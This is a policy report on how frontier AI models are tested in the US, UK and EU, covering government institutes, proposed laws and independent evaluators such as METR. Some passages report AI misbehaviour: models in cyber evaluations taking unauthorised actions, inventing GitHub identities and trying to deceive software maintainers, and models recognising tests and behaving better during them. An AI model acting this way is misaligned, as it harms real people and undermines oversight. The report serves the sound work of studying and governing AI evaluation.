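The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Under its charter, it will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and how agencies could respond better under their existing powers. It had started work by 16 October, so its report should arrive around February 2027. The Force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super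 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

On 3 December, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the Accord and agreed dates with them, as CNA reports.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor. It is also to announce how its controls will detect models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "aim" to have board committees meet by then to review compliance.

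These dates make the Accord easier to check, because an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. However, they do not specify what the auditor should test, so six companies could all meet the deadlines with six different sets of minimum standards.

The Force could do more for joint testing through its contacts with antitrust officials. Ferguson is one of its leaders, and Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department has helped lead a partner task force since November, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). If the two agencies jointly stated that sharing safety tests was lawful, developers would have one less reason not to work together. So far, the Justice Department has instead assigned its task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud.

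### Two institutes with unequal means

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. In INPO's first full year, the US nuclear industry gave it about four times CAISI's budget, adjusted for inflation. Five laboratory trials like the one that tested novices with AI models would cost $9.5 million, leaving CAISI almost nothing for other work.

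CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. In April 2026, the administration hired and fired one director within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's director. AP calls the division "tiny" and reports that it has lost staff.

The institute can stretch its budget by borrowing experts from other agencies and sharing work with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the institute developed with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The questions cover knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to make a particular molecule. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them.

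The models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Researchers had expected more refusals where the danger was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern. CAISI can compare the results across companies because every model was given the same questions.

Partnerships of this kind can also raise doubts about neutrality. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so Meta's competitors might ask who can see the test questions that CAISI holds back. A government institute with enough staff to write its own tests would avoid this concern.

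UK AISI is better equipped, with more than 100 technical staff, and had tested over 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. In April 2026, it examined Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI published the figures within days of Anthropic's announcement, which gave other governments and companies time to prepare before such models spread.

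More money does not prevent accidents. Nolan reports that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in cyber evaluations in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive the people who maintain real software.

UK AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off important cyber safeguards. Testers have good reason to do this, but the case shows that a developer cannot transfer the danger of testing to a government just by handing over the model. UK AISI has since begun building network controls and live monitoring.

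### When several governments run the same test

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Its members have carried out three joint exercises, which are closer to testing with a shared method than the separate agreements are.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. Small differences in method affected the scores, as did techniques for making a large model run faster. Two teams could therefore ask nominally the same model the same questions and get different results.

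In 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and jailbreaks. People and AI models evaluated the answers. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI evaluations sometimes differed from the human ones.

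Translation caused some of the difficulty. A literal translation of an English request may sound odd to a native speaker, so a refusal may reflect the strange wording more than good safeguards. The participants recommended adapting prompts to the local culture and giving human judges clearer instructions.

The third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants focused on problems with testing methods, because an agent's score depends on choices such as which tools it has, how many steps it may take and how often it may retry. An agent that fails one team's test may pass when another team allows more steps or retries.

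These exercises are better evidence of the network's expertise than of its leadership in testing before release. The first two used open-weight models that any institute could download, so the institutes did not need a developer to grant access. The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third. The network has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and science, and Britain coordinates it.

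The results are still useful to developers. If government specialists who want to cooperate get different scores from the same questions, companies with an interest in the outcome probably will too, unless they follow a detailed protocol. A joint scheme would have to specify the model version, the surrounding software, the number of attempts and the rules for judging answers before anyone compared results.

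### Little passes between the companies

CAISI's agreements fit the common-tester design, and taxpayers pay the set-up cost, which might otherwise lead the companies to argue over who pays how much. But joint testing also requires two or more developers to share something, and under these agreements they share little besides the tester.

Each developer's test results go to that developer and the government. NIST describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary product improvements, but not as a way for developers to see each other's results. TRAINS brings together government agencies, not companies. Developers don't cover each other's costs either, since the public pays for the evaluators and each company pays to prepare its own model.

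Institutes can share testing methods more freely than CAISI can share classified or held-back questions. UK AISI has published Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which lets a developer or another institute repeat a test in the same way. The network's reports on its exercises also let others use its lessons about languages and agents.

The June order could create another channel for sharing some test findings. It set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities. If a new model found a flaw in a widely used program during testing, the clearinghouse could confirm it and distribute a fix before attackers learned of the flaw, without revealing the model's test scores.

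Keeping developers' scores separate limits the antitrust risk. It also avoids a danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, where rivals take more risks when they know more about one another. But it means developers repeat one another's mistakes. If CAISI found that the same jailbreak worked on four companies' models, though, it could warn all four without telling them who else was affected.

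### How secure is the government's lead?

Governments have done well on the tasks that hold back private schemes. They have supplied tests, paid the start-up costs and, in CAISI's case, brought five competitors to the same evaluator. No scheme organised by developers has come close to this. It is still unclear whether access will last, whether others will trust the results and what happens to a developer that refuses.

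Voluntary access depends on the government in power. The Trump administration kept its predecessor's agreements, which suggests they can survive a change of party. But it changed their terms and gave the NSA a role that CAISI might have had. According to two former officials, it also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics told AP that political appointees could alter or suppress findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI attention and money.

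Either outcome is possible, but an institute that has no permanent head and does not publish its work is poorly placed to resist pressure. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish summaries would help. Congress could require both and provide a larger budget, which OpenAI has asked for. Democrats won majorities in Congress in the November elections, so legislators may also look harder at dealings between the companies and the White House.

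A government also has its own interests in the companies it tests. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models, and the dispute led to several lawsuits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Anthropic was showing unreleased models to one part of the government while fighting another in court.

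The June order partly answers this concern by providing for confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property. But it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need to rely on its own agreement or on other laws.

National interest can also distort what a government looks for. Clayton said of AI that "the risk of not being first is high", and Trump has told the Force to keep the United States ahead. Officials with that aim would have a reason to examine Chinese models severely and to avoid delaying American ones. In 2025, CAISI published a long comparison that found China's DeepSeek models less capable and less secure than American models. The findings may be correct, but a foreign reader would want to see an American product given the same scrutiny.

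For the same reason, other countries may be reluctant to rely on a classified American test. They can't see the questions or the scores, and they have no say in the threshold. UK AISI partly addresses this, because it has tested some of the same developers' models and publishes more of its findings. Two institutes that answer to different governments are also less likely to hide the same result. But Britain's influence is limited, since most of the leading developers are American and its institute also depends on their consent.

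A government that leads testing but cannot compel it is in its weakest position when a developer refuses to take part. The developer loses the government's advice and perhaps some goodwill, but it can still release its model. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) treats the strain on testing as both a technical problem and a weakness in how the United States governs new risks.

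The government can informally pressure companies that refuse testing. It can prefer tested models when it buys AI, and the president can criticise a company in public. Such pressure worked when OpenAI narrowed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. It would probably work less well on a company that sold little to the government, and hardly at all on Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, whose open models are nearly as capable as the best American ones. CAISI can test those models without permission, but only after their public release.

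## Laws that require testing before release

A law can force a developer to take part, which no rival or standards body can do. In the earlier example of five developers, when the other four paid for a scheme, the fifth gained 2 by joining and 6 by staying out. A penalty of more than 4 for staying out would make joining the better choice. Each developer could also expect its rivals to take part, since they would face the same penalty.

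Even when a law sets penalties, someone has to write the test questions, find the testers and decide what a bad score means. Anthropic, OpenAI and two members of Congress each proposed a federal law in the summer of 2026, and they gave these jobs to different people.

### Amodei's aviation comparison

On 10 June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the US government to block dangerous AI models the way it grounds unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes his demand for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas of risk.

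Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) recommends provisions that lawmakers could turn into a bill. The duties would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The four risks covered are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

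The scheme would work as follows:

1. The developer tests its own models for all four risks. It publishes a system card when it releases a more capable model, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months.
2. Within six months of the law's enactment, the developer starts to engage at least one independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator sees the full risk report, uses the most capable models and can question the company.
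3. The evaluator publishes a review that says whether it disagrees with the developer's estimate of the risks.
4. A government agency can act if the developer skips a step, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency's remedies could include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The framework is less definite about blocking releases than Axios' account of Amodei's plan. It sets out a range of options for that power and allows for governments starting with a lighter one.

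The scheme is also looser than aircraft certification, in which the regulator approves a new design before airlines can fly it. The framework does not require an outsider to examine every model before release. Anthropic's evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which could be months old when a new model comes out.

Its most useful provision for testers covers time and access. Under it, an agency could delay a developer's next model because an evaluator had been rushed, as SecureBio was with Astra.

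One safeguard Anthropic suggests could weaken the agency considerably by barring it from acting on its own view of the danger. A block on safety grounds would need a finding by the developer or its evaluator, so developers would have a strong reason to pick a lenient evaluator. Anthropic recognises this risk and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

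### OpenAI's required test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, gives CAISI the main role in testing. Once the institute had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. This is closer to compulsory joint testing than Anthropic's plan, because a single body would test every covered developer's models.

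CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not approve or block its release. The developer would make that decision, then publish the findings and its response. This would put public pressure on a company with a bad result, but the company could still release the model.

CAISI would also have to finish testing by a legal deadline. If it ran late because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers need some protection from indefinite delays, but this rule would also let them benefit from CAISI's lack of resources. With its present budget, a few large models arriving in the same month could be enough to make CAISI miss its deadlines, allowing developers to release models before testing is finished.

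The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan, argues that most of what the plan needs does not yet exist, including threshold definitions and qualified assessors. Policymakers would have to build much of it. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it wants CAISI to grow before taking on new duties and to fund new assessment organisations.

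By September, OpenAI had moved towards supporting stronger rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national regulation and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He said OpenAI would support serious proposals even if it would have designed them differently. Six days later, OpenAI was reported to be backing the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend a model.

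### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations into three groups, each with more duties than the one before:

- Every such developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it, including the results of any risk assessment.
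- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework. It must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

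The auditor and the verifier assess different things. For example, a company could pass the audit by following its own framework, even if that framework allowed it to release a model with weak biology safeguards, and still receive a bad report from the verifier.

An organisation that wants a verifier's licence must submit its proposed benchmarks and methods to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Once hired, the verifier can demand records, interviews and access to systems. The July text of the bill does not require developers to give verifiers a permanent place inside the company, although Rubio-Licht describes the bill as requiring developers to embed outside evaluators.

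The verifier reports to the government and the developer at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond and 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The bill does not require a new outside test before each release, so a developer that released a model every six weeks could release four between reports. But the verifier must report within seven days if it concludes that a new capability has made its earlier findings out of date, and the under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

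The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would change current practice by making these orders the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in its August blueprint for federal rules, ARI (2026), that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Under the bill, the secretary would have to give reasons in writing, and a court could review a final order.

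| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outside tester | An evaluator the developer engages | CAISI | A licensed verifier the developer hires |
| When | Regularly, starting within six months of the law | Before public release, once CAISI is ready | At least every six months |
| Who could stop a model | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | Nobody outside the company | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
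| What developers would share | Possibly a fund to pay evaluators | One government tester | Nothing, unless they hire the same verifier |

An earlier bill went further than all three. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal for the Energy Department to attack models using techniques a hostile user might try. Releasing a covered model without complying would be illegal and carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

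### How soon it could take effect

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its sponsors have since been rewriting it. The July text would stop states from imposing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would not override stronger state laws. The full text had not appeared by 29 November.

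Obernolte hopes to pass AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Vedomosti reports that the legislation would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. The July version of the FRONTIER Act doesn't include this funding, so either the sponsors have changed the bill or the funding is in a different one.

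Even if the July text became law as early as 1 January 2027, the under secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier received its licence then, very large developers would have another year to hire one. Their first assessments might therefore not begin until mid-2028, and several generations of models could appear before that.

### What the American states have done

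States have moved faster than Congress, but their laws mostly require developers to disclose their own work. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* credits California with the basic model, in which developers publish a safety framework and risk assessments and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model, and neither state's version includes outside audits.

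Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as the law's main difference from those of California and New York. The audits verify what each developer discloses about its safety work. They could catch a company that falsely claimed to have run a test, but the law does not give developers a common test or tester, or make the audit a condition of release.

California's legislature passed two further bills in 2026 about AI assessors and auditors. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence and transparency. Lehane endorsed both while they awaited the governor's decision, although he would prefer Congress to require the assessments. A list of approved assessors does not by itself require developers to hire one, but it could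 help joint testing, because developers that wanted a common tester could more easily agree on one the state had already vetted.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that the modest ones that became law mirror what the industry already does. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common rules and Congress then adopts them. The FRONTIER Act fits this pattern, since its audits build on the Illinois law. Voluntary practice therefore seems to have prepared the way for the laws, as Hassabis expects it to do for the compulsory stage of his plan. But laws that copy existing practice may add little to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out that a well-resourced developer already does everything on OpenAI's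 list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply.

The White House has also limited what states can do. In February, it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Democrats will have full control of six more state governments after the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that states may again act before Congress does (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

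### Outside evaluation under European rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring tests before release. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must evaluate these models, try to make them misbehave and document the results, but they may do this work themselves.

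The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests, and to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The two main exceptions to outside testing are when a developer can show that the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, and when it searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator.

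Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, carry out its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market.

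The European rules give developers a common duty, but each developer still finds its own evaluator and chooses its own tests within the code's requirements. The AI Office can compare the reports it receives, which no American body can do under the state laws, but developers don't have to use the same test questions.

### Would a law lock in bad tests?

Tests of AI models become outdated quickly, as some of OpenAI's biology tests seem to have. If a law required a certain score on a specific benchmark, developers might be training for an outdated test by the time legislators changed the law.

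Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that a law can require a process and leave the tests to specialists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, expects competition among verifiers to improve their methods. The bill requires verifiers applying for a licence to explain how they will keep their methods current, and requires the government to revoke a licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete.

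This does more to address the concern that a law would lock in outdated tests than the concern that good tests don't exist. Under the bill, a model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no benchmark measures that. A verifier would have to combine a model's score on a virology test with estimates of how many people might misuse the model and how much good it might do in medicine. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could hire whichever was easier to satisfy.

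The bill discourages leniency by taking away a verifier's licence if models it has approved turn out to fall short, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could work for years before anyone noticed. It would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The under secretary's power to order repeat assessments is probably a better safeguard. If a second verifier regularly repeated a sample of the first one's assessments, differences in strictness would show up before a disaster happened.

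### How much work a law leaves to others

A legal duty is the most effective way to stop developers from refusing testing, but the size of the penalty matters. According to Biometric Update, $1 million a day would deter even the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act sets the same figure as its maximum fine for breaking the verification rules. That is roughly a fifth of daily revenue for a company at the lower limit for a very large developer, about $1.7 billion a year, but less than 1% for a company with $50 billion a year. Against the richest developers, the bill's power to seek a court order would therefore matter more than the fine. Anthropic's framework would instead scale penalties with a company's worldwide revenue.

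Several of these rules make exceptions when testers are scarce. The European code excuses a developer that cannot find an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a verifier begins only once a licensed verifier has spare capacity. OpenAI's proposal would let a model go on sale if CAISI missed its deadline. These exceptions are sensible, because a duty that nobody can carry out would amount to a ban. But they also mean that the law will have little force until someone builds the testing organisations.

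Developers would pay the verifiers they hired, but the July bill does not specify who would pay for the staff, secure computers and tests a new verifier would need before it could apply for a licence. Anthropic suggests government grants or a pooled fund, and OpenAI wants CAISI to award grants. ARI would allow only government-approved private assessors and wants the government to keep the authority to act when they fail, which also requires public spending on expertise.

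Lawmakers take over brokering an agreement, but the parties still bargain over its terms. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on frontier safety. Anthropic accepts this only if the federal law is at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework, and would still let states regulate other matters. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have spent months on the same question. Obernolte and Trahan are acting much like entrepreneurial leaders, since they drafted a scheme, recruited sponsors from both parties and are now changing the terms to keep their support.

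The bill would let competing verifiers design their own tests, which could produce several incompatible sets. It also does not protect developers from antitrust claims if they cooperate on a common set. OpenAI asks in its blueprint for legal certainty when developers share evaluation methods. Congress could add antitrust protection and require verifiers to run a small core of identical tests alongside their own. The bill may already allow the under secretary to require those core tests, through the power to set minimum requirements for assessments.

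### What a national law cannot reach

The June executive order ruled out a mandatory licence, but Congress could impose one on any company that does business in the United States. A foreign developer with customers or offices there would have reason to comply, but one that released an open model from abroad and had no American assets could ignore a fine. The FRONTIER Act extends an emergency order to modified versions of a model, but people in other countries who had downloaded the original could keep using it.

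Developers can also fall below the thresholds. A company that gives its models away may earn too little to count as very large, even if the models are as capable as its competitors'. Better methods could let others train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic expects this and suggests adding a threshold based on capability. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so a developer that trained a more capable model with less computing could remain exempt until Congress amended the law.

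Governments can influence foreign developers by setting conditions on access to their markets. The European rules bind American developers because those developers want European customers. OpenAI proposes using government purchasing in a similar way, by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, wherever the developer is based. This would have little effect on a foreign model used only by private companies or criminals.

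A developer that sells in several countries may have to repeat similar tests for each government. OpenAI wants common standards that would let one audit count in several jurisdictions. For that to work, European and American officials would have to trust reports from each other's verifiers. Neither legislature can require the other side to do so, so governments would have to negotiate an agreement, perhaps using the methods their testing institutes have already tried together.

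## Independent evaluators and consortia as neutral leaders

Several proposals give the job of carrying out legally required tests to evaluators that sell no models of their own. Some have also begun to organise testing across companies. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop AI evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The group she founded became METR, and in 2026 it assessed four rival developers in a single exercise.

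### What makes an evaluator neutral

An evaluator can be independent of developers in some ways and dependent on them in others. Four questions help to tell how neutral it is:

- Who owns or governs it? An owner can replace its managers.
- Who pays it? A client can take its money elsewhere after a bad result.
- Who grants access to the models? A developer can admit an evaluator once and turn it away the next time.
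- Who controls publication? A bad finding puts little pressure on a company if nobody outside can read it.

METR's ownership and funding support its neutrality. It is a non-profit and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it access to models and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. This support creates some dependence. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that its work with unreleased models and its partly free computing give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

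METR has still published harsh judgements. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development section of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and thought the results were little evidence of the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. A bad review therefore need not end the relationship, though a less prominent evaluator might not want to risk it.

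The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, works on the terms under which evaluators operate. Its standard, AEF-1, describes 20 business days as often necessary for a test. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, a non-profit evaluator. The group can represent evaluators in disputes with developers, but it has an interest in how much access and funding evaluators get.

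The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, also works on standards. A body can write standards without any developer's permission, so its neutrality depends more on who pays its staff and who will have to follow its rules.

MLCommons, the benchmark developer that Nguyen and colleagues suggested for building shared testing tools, is a consortium whose members include AI companies. It can be neutral between those companies, but it is not independent of them. A benchmark that its members write together might be fair to each of them and still be too easy for all of them.

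### One assessment of four developers

METR announced its plan for a joint exercise before it had any results. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it intended to assess each company periodically and combine the assessments into public reports on the whole industry. The assessments would cover loss of control, the danger that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and the developers cannot stop them.

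Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR on structuring the exercise and negotiating the agreements, describes how it worked:

1. Each developer gave METR technical access to its models.
2. METR also reviewed non-public information about what the models could do, how well they followed their developers' intentions and what controls the company had in place.
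3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. It then published one report, more than 300 pages long, that summarised its findings across all four.

METR published the joint report in May 2026, about six months after setting out the plan. The Frontier Model Forum, by comparison, took 20 months to get its members to sign a voluntary information-sharing agreement.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that broad analysis and deep access let METR publish a statement bounding the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. An evaluator that has seen only a finished model has to caveat everything it was not shown, such as how the company monitors the model internally. But a bound on the risk soon goes out of date because it describes the models and controls that existed at the time.

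The pilot differs from a pre-deployment test because METR assessed companies instead of individual models about to be released. METR considers this much more promising for misalignment than an assessment at public release. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a model could sabotage its developer's research before then. Release matters more for biological weapons, because it gives people outside the company access to the model. A periodic review could also miss a model that a company trained and released between two rounds.

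Meta's participation in METR's exercise is the best evidence that a neutral body can broker an agreement. Meta had declined to sign the European code of practice in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg later rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. But to join the exercise, Meta needed only an agreement with METR, which would send it a private report. It did not have to accept a rival's rules or show a rival its models.

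The same structure limits the antitrust risk, since no company receives another's private report or promises to act on it. It also limits what the companies can learn from each other. If METR found that one developer's monitoring caught a problem that the other three missed, it could describe the method in the public report only as far as that developer's confidentiality terms allowed.

### The consortium proposed in 2023

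Three years earlier, in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) had proposed a more ambitious plan for an organisation whose members would include both AI developers and outside evaluators. They listed six outside evaluators of large-scale risks, including the group that became METR. They thought that only the RAND Corporation had a strong record of objective and robust research, and that the others that tested frontier models had close ties to the developers.

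They expected four main problems if evaluators continued to work separately:

- Developers would keep choosing evaluators they already knew, who might overlook risks such as the concentration of economic or political power.
- If a law required approval from an accredited evaluator, the most lenient ones would attract the most customers. An evaluator that seldom found problems might then see less reason to look hard for them.
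- Several groups might study deception while nobody studied some other danger, because no one decided how to divide the work.
- Evaluators had no common definitions, no reporting standards and no regular way to tell one another about faulty methods or dangerous results.

The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them to suitable organisations and accredit the evaluators. It could, for example, ask one group to test cyber skills, another to test for deception and a third to repeat some of both groups' tests. It would also help coordinate the response when a test revealed a serious danger.

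Like a common tester, the consortium would also reduce the number of agreements needed. If six developers each dealt separately with twelve evaluators, they would need 72 agreements, compared with 18 if every organisation dealt only with the consortium.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommended consulting the organisations concerned, doing more research and holding workshops before writing a final proposal and seeking funding. Someone would therefore have had to pay for much of the design and brokering before the consortium had a budget. Having developers as members would also have complicated the consortium's neutrality, because they would have had a say in a body that accredited their evaluators.

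By late 2026, different organisations were each doing part of this work. The Frontier Model Forum lets developers exchange warnings, the AI Evaluator Forum has written minimum terms for tests, and METR has applied the same method to four companies. California's plan to designate qualified assessors could supply some of the accreditation.

Developers still largely decide how to divide the work. In November 2026, OpenAI chose four outside assessors and agreed on a different subject with each, but nobody was responsible for checking whether Anthropic's evaluators were covering the gaps. The coordinated response is even harder to build, because a promise to hold back one company's model when another's fails would bring back the antitrust problem that Felstead identified.

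### What evaluators asked for inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both promised employee-like access, which goes well beyond ordinary testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that in ordinary testing an outsider often has only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

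Evaluators and an OpenAI researcher have both raised the concern that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Working inside a company also helps with this problem, because an evaluator who can study training records and examples of internal use has evidence from situations that the model was less likely to treat as tests.

Six days after the promises, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what such arrangements would need to be credible. The open letter has five conditions:

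1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier companies do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can ask for redactions only within a time limit and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
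4. Companies do not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and its funding is secure even if it reaches one.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Customers' data can stay off limits.

More than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR, SecureBio or Transluce, which would benefit from better terms. Their interest doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, but companies and governments may want people outside the field to help turn them into a standard.

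### What Anthropic and OpenAI have given

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although Accenture did not meet the letter's condition on other business. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A damaging report could therefore hurt products that another part of Accenture helps to promote. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict.

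The arrangement with METR comes much closer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand a frontier developer's systems as well as the developer does. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

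Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions to METR's findings but cannot veto them. METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom, because Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
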